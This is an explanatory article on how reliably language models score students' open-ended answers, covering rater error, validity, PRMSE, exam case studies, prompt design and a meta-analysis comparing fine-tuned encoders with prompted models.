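# How reliable language models are at scoring students' written answers, and which decisions their scores can support

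## How language models came to score students' writing

Automated scoring, the use of computer programs to mark answers that students write in their own words, dates from the 1960s. In the last few years, schools, exam bodies and learning platforms have started using large language models, which are general-purpose text generators like those behind ChatGPT. These models can mark an answer once someone has typed in the marking rules.

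Researchers in Israel asked high-school students to explain why people with anaemia, who have too few red blood cells, find exercise difficult. One student's whole answer, translated from Hebrew in *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (2024), was "Anemic people are tired because they have few red blood cells." The marking rules list ten elements of a full explanation, including a change in the rate or amount of energy production. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to score 1 if this element is present in the response and 0 if it is not. The student mentions tiredness but not energy production, so a model that applies the instruction correctly gives the answer a 0. A classmate who wrote that "less available energy is produced in the body's cells" earns a 1.

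A learning platform could respond to that 0 by immediately showing the student a hint, perhaps a question about what cells use oxygen for. A teacher could take the students who scored 0 aside next lesson to go over respiration. An exam body could add up the ten labels and award a mark out of ten. This last use is plausible because the question resembles ones that often appear on Israel's national matriculation exam, and Texas already uses automated scoring for written answers on its state tests.

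### The basic terms

The student's sentence is an *open-ended answer*, a response the student writes in their own words, from one sentence to an essay. Testing specialists call it a constructed response. A *rubric* is a set of written rules for what an answer must contain to earn each score. A *criterion* is one separately judged requirement in the rubric, such as the one about energy production.

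Some rubrics describe a few levels of quality instead of listing points to check, and the marker picks the level that fits best. *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark (a shared set of answers for comparing scoring systems), uses this kind of rubric. Under its prompt, the model must return the exact name of the best-matching level, add one to three sentences of reasoning, and ignore style unless the rubric requires otherwise. A *label* is the category or score that a person or a model assigns to an answer, such as a 0 or the name of a level. Researchers test a model by comparing its labels with *reference labels*, the human labels that they treat as correct.

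The *construct* is the knowledge or skill that the score should measure. Here it is roughly the ability to explain how a shortage of oxygen limits the energy available to the body. The label describes only the eleven words the student wrote. Even if 0 is the correct score for those words, the student may understand respiration well and simply have thought that a short answer was enough.

A *large language model* is a program with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training sets the parameters by having the program predict text across enormous collections of writing. The user supplies a prompt, the model generates text in reply, and the scoring software records a reply such as "0" as a label. Users often know little about the model's training data and usually cannot trace why it produced one score rather than another.

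### Reliability and validity

Two concepts from testing theory are central to judging any scorer, human or machine. *Reliability* is how consistently an answer gets the same score across occasions, raters, prompts or model versions. *Validity* is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores.

*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) uses a ten-word spelling test to distinguish reliability from validity. If a pupil spells eight words correctly, any two markers will give 8 out of 10, and they will give it again next week, so the marking is about as reliable as marking gets. The score is also decent evidence that the pupil can spell similar words, but it is poor evidence that the pupil writes well, because writing involves much more than spelling. It therefore makes little sense to call a test "valid" without saying what its score is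 supposed to show.

The distinction matters more with machines, since a machine can measure the wrong thing very consistently. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company No More Marking sells AI-assisted judging of school writing, give the extreme example of a program that measures only an essay's length. Its scores would be almost perfectly reproducible. They would also look sensible for a while, since longer essays tend to be better, until teachers noticed and began teaching students to be long-winded. The company finds that its AI judges agree with one another more than its human judges do, but this is evidence only of reliability, since a program that measured length would pass the same check.

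### History: from counted commas to written instructions

The length-counter is a caricature of an early essay-scoring project, Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page began in December 1964. Page was an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut and a former English teacher. He described the project in 1967 in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, where he coined two terms. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that tends to accompany that quality, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

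The program had thirty proxes. Clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards, and the computer counted commas, dashes, prepositions and spelling errors, measured the average length of a word, and so on. At least four teachers had already judged each essay. Page then used multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that brought a sum of this form as close as possible to the teachers' judgments:

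predicted score = constant + w₁ × (average word length) + w₂ × (number of commas) + … + w₃₀ × (thirtieth prox)

Page's predictions, based on thirty crude counts, correlated .71 with the teachers' scores, which means they accounted for about half of the variation in those scores. Page also used weights derived from one set of 138 essays to score 138 essays by other students. Correlations between pairs of the five judges, four teachers and a computer, ranged from .44 to .61, and the table's heading challenged readers to identify the computer.

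In a follow-up, eight teachers rated each of 256 essays on five traits. The same thirty counts predicted the ratings of creativity slightly better than the ratings of mechanics (.66 against .64, after a correction for the number of predictors). The essays that teachers found creative happened to have more of whatever the program counted, though features such as commas and long words do not themselves make an essay creative. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, so scrambling the words within each sentence would presumably have left an essay's score about the same.

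Computing was too expensive in the 1960s for the idea to spread, and Page came back to it around 1990. The researchers tuned the revived program on 1,014 essays that at least two people had scored (Education Week, 1995). By then others were building engines too, and the American testing organisation ETS put one, e-rater, into commercial use in 1999. Engines of this generation use better proxes. Language specialists design each feature by hand to match some part of the rubric, such as grammar, mechanics or the development of ideas, and a fairly simple statistical model combines the features to predict human ratings (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024, *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*). Designing the features is slow, but anyone can look at them to find out why an essay scored low.

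After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers could skip most of the hand-design. BERT is an *encoder*, which turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on answers that people have already scored, changing its parameters until the embeddings separate answers scored one from answers scored zero. For the two biology questions in their study (the other asks why smoking impairs exercise), Gurin Schleifer and colleagues fine-tuned a Hebrew relative of BERT on the answers of 669 students. They used a separate classifier for each criterion of each question, twenty in all.

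That recipe depended on the human scores. In *Anna Karenina Strikes Again*, researchers ran the same 669 students' answers through a Hebrew encoder without any fine-tuning and used a clustering program to group the embeddings. They hoped to recover the "knowledge profiles" that experts' criterion-by-criterion scoring had revealed, which a teacher might use to divide a class into groups. The main method scored between .12 and .19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random grouping would give. It picked out the fully correct answers moderately well and mixed up the rest. The encoder was small by current standards, and a newer model might do better.

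Generative models, the current stage, can also work without scored answers. The user writes a prompt that contains the rubric and the student's answer, and the model generates a label. Some users add a few scored examples to the prompt, which is called *few-shot prompting* and doesn't change the model's parameters. In the biology study, the encoder was fine-tuned on 669 students' answers, while the prompts contained two to ten examples per criterion, few enough that a teacher could write such a prompt in an afternoon.

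### What the last step removed

Page's regression, the hand-made engines and the fine-tuned encoders differ enormously in sophistication, but people adjusted all of them until their output came close to human scores. A prompted model has not been adjusted in this way. Casabianca and colleagues, who propose a framework for the validity evidence that such scores need, point out that without fine-tuning on human ratings, the model has no explicit connection to them. It may still agree with teachers very well, because its training text contains a lot of biology and probably a lot of marking, but no one can know how well until someone compares its scores with theirs.

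The older engines also needed testing, since a formula that fits one batch of essays can fail on the next. But building one required human-scored answers, and the developers could hold some of those back for a test. A school can prompt a language model to score answers without having any human-scored ones, and it then has no way to measure the model's errors.

How much this matters in practice varies widely. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues had an expert score both answers from 152 new students, then counted how many of the ten criteria each of the other raters labelled differently from the expert. The table gives the averages. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are older than those on sale in December 2026. Each model's prompt included ten examples per criterion.

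| Rater | Smoking question | Anaemia question |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 3.86 |

The last row matters most. The two questions share a rubric and call for nearly the same explanation. On the smoking question, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the prompted models and close to the fine-tuned encoder. On the anaemia question, it disagreed with the expert on almost four in ten criteria, compared with an average of five in ten for coin tosses. The researchers had reused prompts written for GPT-4o, so a different prompt might well have fixed this. Still, a school that had tested the model only on the smoking question would have had no warning that it scored the anaemia question so poorly.

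*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports a similar swing within one model. GPT-4o scored students' written evaluations of scientific evidence, and its agreement with human raters reached a Cohen's kappa of .731 to .754, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without context in the prompts or human oversight, kappa fell to −.051. The researchers removed both together, so the result cannot show which mattered more.

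Tests of language models' scoring can also produce very good results. One study used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the national exams that British students take at about 16. Two examiners had marked every answer. According to OpenTrain AI's summary of the abstract, the best off-the-shelf models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. A summary of an abstract is thin evidence, but I see no conflict with the biology results. Different questions and prompts gave different results, and only testing showed which ones the models handled well.

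### Formative and summative use

How good a test result has to be depends on how the label is used. In *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, Brookhart and DePascale (2025) distinguish *formative* assessment, whose main purpose is to inform teaching and learning, from *summative* assessment, whose main purpose is to certify or report learning. Using the anaemia label to give a hint or regroup the class is formative, while using it for an exam mark is summative.

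Brookhart and DePascale adopt a definition by the education researchers Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam. Under it, classroom practice is formative to the extent that teachers, students or their peers use evidence of achievement to choose next steps that are likely to be better than the ones they would have chosen without it. Because the definition concerns decisions, the same score of 0 can serve a formative purpose during the school year and a summative one at the end. The value of a score also depends on what the teacher would do without it. A fairly inaccurate label may still help a teacher who would otherwise guess from a few raised hands, but it may add nothing for one who already goes through every answer carefully.

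Suppose a model gets 5% of its labels wrong and its errors are independent. In a class of 30 scored on one criterion, that means one or two wrong labels. A student who wrongly gets a 0 loses a minute to an unnecessary hint, and the student's next reply will probably expose the mistake. Wrongly giving a 1 is worse and harder to notice, because the student sees no hint and the gap stays hidden until later work reveals it. A student put in the wrong group may waste a lesson, though a teacher who talks to the group can correct that the same day. A single formative error does little harm, but the harm can add up if a model keeps making the same mistake about the same student. Brookhart and DePascale also note that some studies have found that feedback harms performance.

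If the same model scored an exam question with ten criteria for 50,000 candidates, the chance of getting all ten labels right for a candidate would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so some 20,000 candidates would have at least one wrong label. A single mark makes no difference to most of them, but it can decide a university place for a candidate one mark below a grade boundary, and no teacher will go over the answer with that candidate the next morning. To get the mark corrected, the candidate has to suspect an error and appeal, and a person has to mark the answer again, possibly after the university has filled the place.

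## Making the human labels the model is judged against

An error rate such as the 5% assumed above comes from comparing a model's labels with human ones. Human labels contain errors too, and a careless set can make a model look better or worse than it is. Testing organisations limit those errors with a procedure that mostly predates language models, and a school can follow a smaller version of it.

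### Writing the rubric and scoring twice

Rewording the rubric is often the easiest way to improve the human labels. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) gives the example of a reading question that originally awarded 3 points for "a thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two supporting details. The revised rubric asked for "the required concept" and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement between raters by up to 30%, presumably because raters can agree more easily on whether a concept is present than on what counts as thorough. The gain is worth having only if the question was not meant to measure thoroughness.

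ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) recommends that a panel of experts agree on scores for a set of example answers, including odd ones such as off-topic replies, before raters are trained. Raters study some of these answers and have to pass a qualifying test on others. During live scoring, the organisers mix more pre-scored answers into each rater's queue (every tenth or twentieth answer in the report's two case studies) to catch anyone whose scoring has drifted. Raters receive answers at random, with as little information about the student as possible.

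At least two raters should score each answer used to test a model, without seeing each other's labels or the model's. A rater who sees the model's label first may go along with it, which would inflate the model's apparent accuracy. The organisers then measure how well the raters agree. In one of the ETS case studies, agreement on a five-point writing scale normally ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a chance-corrected measure of agreement for ordered scores, and staff investigated any month when it fell outside that range.

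Low agreement is often a sign that the rubric needs more work. A school might have two teachers score 50 answers, talk through every disagreement, rewrite the rubric and then score a fresh batch independently. The first 50 shouldn't count towards the final agreement figure, because the teachers have already discussed them.

### Settling disputes and setting answers aside

For ordered scores, the usual solution is to average the two raters' scores and call in a third rater when they are far apart. For yes/no labels, a third rater can break the tie. If each rater gets 5% of 1,000 answers wrong and their errors are independent, the first two agree on about 905 answers and are both wrong on two or three of those. The third rater decides the other 95 and gets about five wrong. This takes 2,095 readings and leaves roughly seven wrong labels, compared with 50 for a single rater. Measurement Incorporated's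 *The Quest for Consistency* likewise recommends double scoring and resolving all responses when a testing programme wants to maximise accuracy. Any estimate of rater error depends on the original labels, so they are worth keeping alongside the settled one.

Some of the answers must then be hidden from whoever writes the prompt. Otherwise that person will adjust the wording until the model scores those answers correctly, or will use them as the scored examples in the prompt, and the test will overstate how well the model does on new students. Choosing among prompts has the same effect. If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 93% on a test of 200 answers by luck alone. To get a fair estimate, the chosen prompt has to be run once on answers that weren't used to choose it.

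### The Estonian school-leaving essays

Estonia's national essay exam shows how often experts disagree even under a careful procedure. Two experts score each upper-secondary essay without seeing the other's score, and the student gets the average. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third expert reads the essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of 7,220 essays went to a third review in 2023, and ten needed a fourth. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays went to a third review. Students lodged 69 appeals in 2023, and 51% of them raised the score. In 2024 they lodged 96, and 60% raised the score. Only about one student in a hundred appealed, presumably those with the most reason to suspect a mistake, so the share of successful appeals can't be used to estimate how many of the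 other scores were wrong.

The researchers tested language models on essays from a digital trial exam in spring 2024, 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria, with 0 to 3 points for each and a maximum total of 27. The prompts contained the rubric but no scored examples, and each model scored each criterion in a separate request. Grading all the ninth-grade essays this way with GPT-4.1 cost about $20. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. In the table, "bias" is how far the model's average total was above or below the human average, and "typical error" is the average gap between the model's total and the mean of the two human totals.

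| Grade and model | Bias (points) | Typical error (points) | Within "human range" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th: Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9th: Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9th: GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9th: GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9th: o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12th: Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th: GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12th: GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

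Most of GPT-4.1's error on the twelfth-grade essays came from scoring them too high, and a prompt that warned against leniency barely reduced it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the younger students too low and the older ones too high, so a correction based on one exam would have made its scores on the other less accurate.

For the "human range" in the last column, the researchers added up the lower of the two human scores on each criterion, then did the same with the higher scores. Suppose one rater gives 2 points on five criteria and 1 point on the other four, and the second rater does the reverse. Their totals are 14 and 13, but the range runs from 9 to 18. A model total of 10 would count as within it, despite being three points below the lower human total. Even by this lenient standard, between 32% and 64% of the models' totals fell outside the range. These figures, from the paper's own table,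 contradict its conclusion that the models were "always staying within the human score range".

On each criterion, the researchers also compare the model's distance from the two raters' average score with each rater's distance from it. This comparison favors the raters, because the average includes their own scores. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a perfect scorer would miss the average by as much as the raters do, and a model as error-prone as one rater would miss it by about 1.7 times as much. So where the models came close to the raters' distance, as they did on vocabulary, they performed better than the comparison suggests.

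For the five criteria that concern language, the team also trained conventional statistical models on features such as missing commas and word variety. These matched or beat the language models, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and formatting. The statistical models had an advantage because they could predict 1.5 when the raters had given 1 and 2, while the language models had to pick a whole number.

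### What rater error does to the comparison

Many studies report that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, as in the mock-GCSE result in the previous section. Some arithmetic shows that this is a low standard.

Take a yes/no criterion and two raters who each err independently on 5% of answers. They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), which comes to 90.5%. A perfect scorer agrees with either rater whenever that rater is right, 95% of the time. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

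| Each rater's error rate | Two raters agree | A perfect scorer agrees with one rater | Wrong labels left after a third rater breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.1% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 10.4% |

A model that agrees with human raters only as often as they agree with each other makes about as many errors as one rater, provided its errors are independent of theirs. That may be good enough if the raters are careful, but if they each get one answer in five wrong, the model can get one in five wrong too and still match their level of agreement.

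Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the equivalent for ordered scores. In ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by English learners, pairs of trained raters agree at a QWK of only about 0.50, which suggests that roughly half of the variation in a single rater's scores is noise. Averaging two raters halves the noise, so about two-thirds of the variation in the average is real. Against that average, even a perfect scorer could reach a QWK of only about 0.82, roughly the square root of two-thirds, and a scorer exactly as noisy as one human would reach 0.58. A system that beats the human figure of 0.50 on these essays may therefore still fall short of both. Uto lists two systems, neither of them a prompted language model, and the better one averages 0.69, which is above the 0.58 for a single rater but well below 0.82.

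All of this assumes independent errors, and ETS warns that a mistake all raters share doesn't show up as disagreement between them. Suppose two raters and a model all wrongly give credit to the same 40 answers out of 1,000, perhaps because these mention energy without saying that less of it is produced. Each also makes independent errors on 1% of the remaining answers. Their individual error rates are still 5%, but the raters now agree with each other, and with the model, 98.1% of the time. A perfect scorer would agree with each rater only 95% of the time, so it would rank below the flawed model on this test.

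If a school knows its raters' error rate, it can correct for it, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, but only if the model's errors are independent of the raters' once the correct label is given. With 5% rater error in both directions, the simplest version is:

model's error rate = (0.95 − observed agreement) ÷ 0.90

Agreement of 91% would give an error rate of 4.4%. The 98.1% in the example would give −3.4%. An error rate can't be negative, so this result suggests that the errors overlap or that the estimate of rater error is too high. The errors may overlap somewhat even when the result is plausible.

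Real models seem to share some of human raters' tendencies but not others. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that, on one set of school essays, length correlated 0.71 with human scores and 0.39 with a model's scores. Longer essays may well be better, but if part of the human correlation comes from raters rewarding length for its own sake, the model agrees with them less because it doesn't do the same.

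The direction of the disagreements can help separate the model's faults from the raters'. Random rater error should put human labels above the model's about as often as below. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a model called Jev Choice scored below the human label in 99.5% of its errors on ELLIPSE. Random error in the labels can't explain that, so the model and the raters were applying different standards, though the count doesn't establish whose was right. Models also differ in severity far more than trained raters do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 essays and found 8 to 15 times as much variation in severity as among trained raters, after matching the two groups for overall spread.

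### PRMSE: estimating the error-free score

Because noisy raters lower every ordinary agreement figure, two models tested against different raters are hard to compare. PRMSE, short for *proportional reduction in mean squared error*, is an attempt to remove the noise. It measures how well the model predicts each answer's "true score", the average that the answer would get from an endless supply of raters:

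PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between model score and true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than giving every student the average. No one can observe the true scores, but double scoring makes it possible to estimate both parts of the formula. Here is an example with two raters per answer:

1. The squared difference between the two raters averages 0.40. Half of that, 0.20, is the error variance of one rater, and the average of two raters has half as much again, 0.10.
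2. The raters' average scores have a variance of 0.90. Subtracting the 0.10 of error leaves 0.80 for the true scores.
3. The squared gap between the model and the raters' average is 0.26. Subtracting the same 0.10 leaves 0.16.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.80. Without the correction, the figure would have been 1 − 0.26 ÷ 0.90 = 0.71.

In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated answers with known true scores. They compared one fixed set of machine scores with scores from raters of varying quality. The uncorrected figure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. They recommend at least 1,000 double-scored answers, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. Small samples can give meaningless values, including some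 above 1. Few schools will have that many answers to one question, so PRMSE is mainly a tool for exam bodies and large platforms.

Even with a large sample, PRMSE has two problems. There is no widely accepted criterion for how high it should be, as Casabianca notes in *PRMSE for Automated Scores*. A more basic problem is that PRMSE corrects for the errors raters make individually but not for the errors they share. The "true" score is only what raters would award on average, so if they all give credit to the same wrong answers, the true score includes that mistake.

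*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports PRMSE for four models on answers from Massachusetts state tests. GPT-5 reached 0.946 in mathematics but only 0.231 on written expression in English, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with 0.694. The difference between subjects is probably real, since ordinary agreement measures also show it. The exact values are less certain, because each is based on between 110 and 310 answers, and the paper describes a single official score per answer while acknowledging that PRMSE needs more than one.

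### When human consensus should count as truth

When people make the same error, comparing their labels with each other won't reveal it, so someone outside the group has to check. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, a task similar to scoring student answers. They could give each message any of 72 codes, such as "Unit Planning". An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them.

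The usual measure of agreement is the overlap between two sets of codes (the number of codes in both, divided by the number in either). It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Yet in the 515 human–model comparisons where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human codes 51.5% of the time and the models' codes 48.5%, a difference well within chance. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes in 59% of its comparisons with people and Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 58%, though neither result is clearly different from 50%. The figures were 49% for GPT-5.5, 40% for GPT-4o and 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

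The human coders agreed moderately well about when to apply "ELA Skills Development", which covers English language arts, but the expert's judgments suggest that they all applied it too narrowly. When only one side had applied the code, the expert backed the model 61% of the time and the human 30%. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which involves adapting a task to different levels, the expert backed people 86% of the time and models 27%. These percentages are rough because half of the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs.

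The study relied on a single expert, which limits what it proves. Nobody measured how often a second expert would have agreed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the coders. The study shows that a large gap in agreement need not mean a gap in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the models were right and the people wrong. It also suggests that shared habits can come from training. The coders had gone through three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed borderline cases and wrote a joint protocol. Such training is standard because it reduces random error, but it can also lead all the coders to make the same mistake.

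Whether consensus counts as truth depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If it means the mark an answer earns under an exam body's rules, the settled judgment of the body's senior examiners comes close to defining the correct label. A model that applies a different interpretation of the rubric is wrong, even if that interpretation is sensible, because students prepared for the examiners' version. If the label is supposed to show whether a student holds a particular misconception, the examiners are inferring what the student thinks, and they can all be wrong. Other evidence, such as a short interview or a follow-up question, can then outweigh their judgment.

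In either case, an outside expert should check a sample of the labels blind, and the sample has to include answers on which the raters and the model agreed. Checking only the disputed answers would miss all 40 shared errors in the example, though it takes less time. A random sample of 100 undisputed answers would contain about four of them.

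## Setting up the model and checking that it repeats itself

Once a school has human labels it trusts, it can use them to compare ways of setting up the model. The prompt writer must decide whether to ask for one overall score or a judgment on each criterion, how to show the model what each score means, whether to ask for reasons, and how many times to run the model.

### One score or one judgment per criterion

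An overall score takes one request per answer and suits essays that people also mark on general impression. It doesn't show a teacher what the student left out, so separate labels make more sense for a checklist like the ten biology criteria. The software can request all the labels in one reply or send a separate request for each.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces *halo*, the tendency of a general impression to influence the scores for individual criteria. Halo fell by about half when Sunkavalli had models score essays this way. The effect on accuracy is less clear. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 523 combinations of prompt, model and task on 631 answers by German university students. All 15 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. On medical tasks with 12 to 20 criteria, asking about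 the criteria one after another in a continuing conversation often worked best. On an economics task with fewer criteria, single-criterion prompts brought no clear improvement.

The extra requests cost little. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) estimated prices for Khan Academy, an online learning organisation that sends one request per criterion. In March 2026, a thousand requests cost between $0.27 (GPT-5.4 Nano with no reasoning) and $6.12 (GPT-5.4 with a lot of reasoning). At those prices, scoring ten criteria would cost between $0.08 and $1.84 for a class of 30, and between $135 and $3,060 for 50,000 exam candidates. The students in the study wrote only about 20 words each, so essays would cost more.

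### A sample prompt

This invented prompt covers the energy criterion from the anaemia question:

```
You are scoring one criterion in a high-school biology answer.

Question: Why do people with anaemia find exercise difficult?
Criterion: The answer refers to a change in the rate or amount
of energy production.
Score 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.
Ignore spelling and style. Do not give credit for ideas that
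the student has not stated.

Scored examples:
"Their cells release less energy." Score: 1
"They run out of breath quickly." Score: 0

Student's answer: "Anemic people are tired because they have
few red blood cells."

Reply in JSON with three fields, in this order: "evidence"
(the relevant words, or "none"), "reason" (one sentence) and
"score" (0 or 1).
```

A correct reply would look like this:

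```
{"evidence": "none",
 "reason": "The answer mentions tiredness, not energy production.",
 "score": 0}
```

JSON is a standard text format that lets the scoring software pick out the label, but models don't always use it correctly. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) had six models score written answers by teachers in Tennessee who hoped to become school principals, and about 4% of the replies were in the wrong format. The software should reject such replies and ask again. If it records them as 0, students lose marks because of a formatting error.

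### Instructions, examples or fine-tuning

The sample prompt includes two scored examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. Rubin and Grissom compared three versions of their prompts: instructions only, instructions with scored examples, and instructions with scored examples and a step-by-step explanation of each score. They measured agreement with the average human score using the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding examples raised the ICC by 0.07 on average, and adding examples with explanations raised it by 0.10.

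The weaker models gained most from the examples. On a question about how well the writer had reasoned, Amazon's Nova Lite rose from 0.40 to 0.60 with explained examples. Across all the questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, gained at most 0.03 from plain examples and 0.03 to 0.06 from explained ones. A teacher using a recent model may therefore lose little by leaving examples out, although a few borderline ones take little effort to add and test.

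Fine-tuning takes hundreds of scored answers to each question, but in the biology study the fine-tuned encoder came closer to the expert's scores than any prompted model did. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a related task. Prompted language models were no better than small classifiers based on BERT at sorting students' chat messages into fixed categories. An exam body that reuses a question for years and already has hundreds of scored answers to it has good reason to test a fine-tuned encoder alongside a prompted model, but a teacher who has just written a question won't have the scored answers needed to train one.

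### Hardy's meta-analysis

The largest comparison of encoders with text-generating models is *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 890 results from eight earlier studies. All the results come from tests on ASAP-SAS, a public set of American school students' short answers to ten questions, five on science and five on reading. Each result is the QWK between one model's scores and human scores on one question. Hardy used a regression to estimate how QWK varied with the type of question and the type of model, allowing for similarities among results from the same study, model or training method.

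The paper's abstract puts the shortfall of GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, at 0.37 compared with encoders. That looks like a difference in QWK, but it isn't one. The regression works on a transformed scale, Fisher's z:

z = ½ × ln((1 + QWK) ÷ (1 − QWK))

On this scale the estimated effect is −0.39. The paper's table converts each coefficient back on its own, and −0.39 becomes −0.37. A coefficient is a difference between two z values, however, so it gives a change in QWK only once there is a starting point. A QWK of 0.78 is roughly what the regression gives for an encoder on a science question:

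1. A QWK of 0.78 is a z of about 1.05.
2. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.66.
3. Converting 0.66 back gives a QWK of about 0.58, a fall of 0.20.

The same steps put the other effects into ordinary units:

| Change | Effect on z | QWK, starting from 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style model instead of an encoder | −0.39 | 0.58 |
| Reading question instead of science | −0.21 | 0.68 |
| Ten times as many parameters | +0.06 | 0.80 |
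| Human raters agree more on the question | 0.00 | 0.78 |

A fall of 0.20 is still large, but it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to about 0.41. Hardy warns readers to consider only the direction of the effects, not how large they are, and even the direction of some effects is doubtful. A more conventional method of fitting the same regression gives a smaller disadvantage for GPT-style models, with an interval that includes zero. Hardy also reran the analysis without two studies that contained errors, which left 490 results. Only one of the nine regressions then showed a clear disadvantage for GPT-style models, and the benefit of size disappeared or slightly reversed. All nine still showed lower agreement on reading questions.

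The comparison between model types is also uneven, because researchers had fine-tuned every encoder in the data on scored answers, while about six in seven of the GPT-style results came from prompts alone. A simpler explanation, that fine-tuning on hundreds of scored answers helps, fits the results equally well as Hardy's explanation that GPT-style models do worse because they learn by predicting the next piece of text. One study of prompted models, with a median QWK of only 0.45, supplied 360 of the 890 results. The models are also old. They include GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the newest is GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025.

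The last row of the table is the most useful one for a school. Hardy found no sign that questions people find easy to mark are safer to automate, but with only ten questions, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link. One question asked students to name one trait of a character called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.97, while GPT-4 reached about 0.50. In Hardy's tests, language models often accepted "frustrated" or "caring for her sister" as traits, although the first is a passing emotion and the second is something she does. More detailed instructions on this point made little difference.

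Published results may also make the models look better than they are. Hardy found 75 studies that had tested language models on these answers, and 65 of them either didn't report QWK or left out some of the ten questions. Hardy suspects that researchers tended to leave out the questions their models did worst on.

### More favourable results

Some later tests look much better. In 2025, three OpenAI models marked 18,000 worked solutions to college algebra questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The best of them, GPT-4.1 mini, matched the human marks 94.4% of the time. Using the majority mark from ten runs raised agreement to 94.5%, a gain of nine solutions.

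That result is less useful to schools than the number of solutions suggests, because other language models, not students, wrote all of them, and checking a final answer against a key is one of the easiest kinds of marking. Even so, GPT-4o failed badly in some cases that the overall figure doesn't show. On one question, it marked 44% of the solutions as correct, while people marked 17% as correct.

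Rubin and Grissom used real answers, though adults wrote them. One question asked what the writer would do about two candidates for a teaching job, one with better exam results and the other better liked. The best models reached an ICC of 0.96 with the average human score when labeling which candidate the writer preferred, compared with 0.86 among the human scorers. For the priorities the writer mentioned, the figures were 0.71 for the models and 0.56 for the humans. The best model did worse than the humans on the quality of the reasoning, the label that depended most on judgment, reaching 0.74 against their 0.79.

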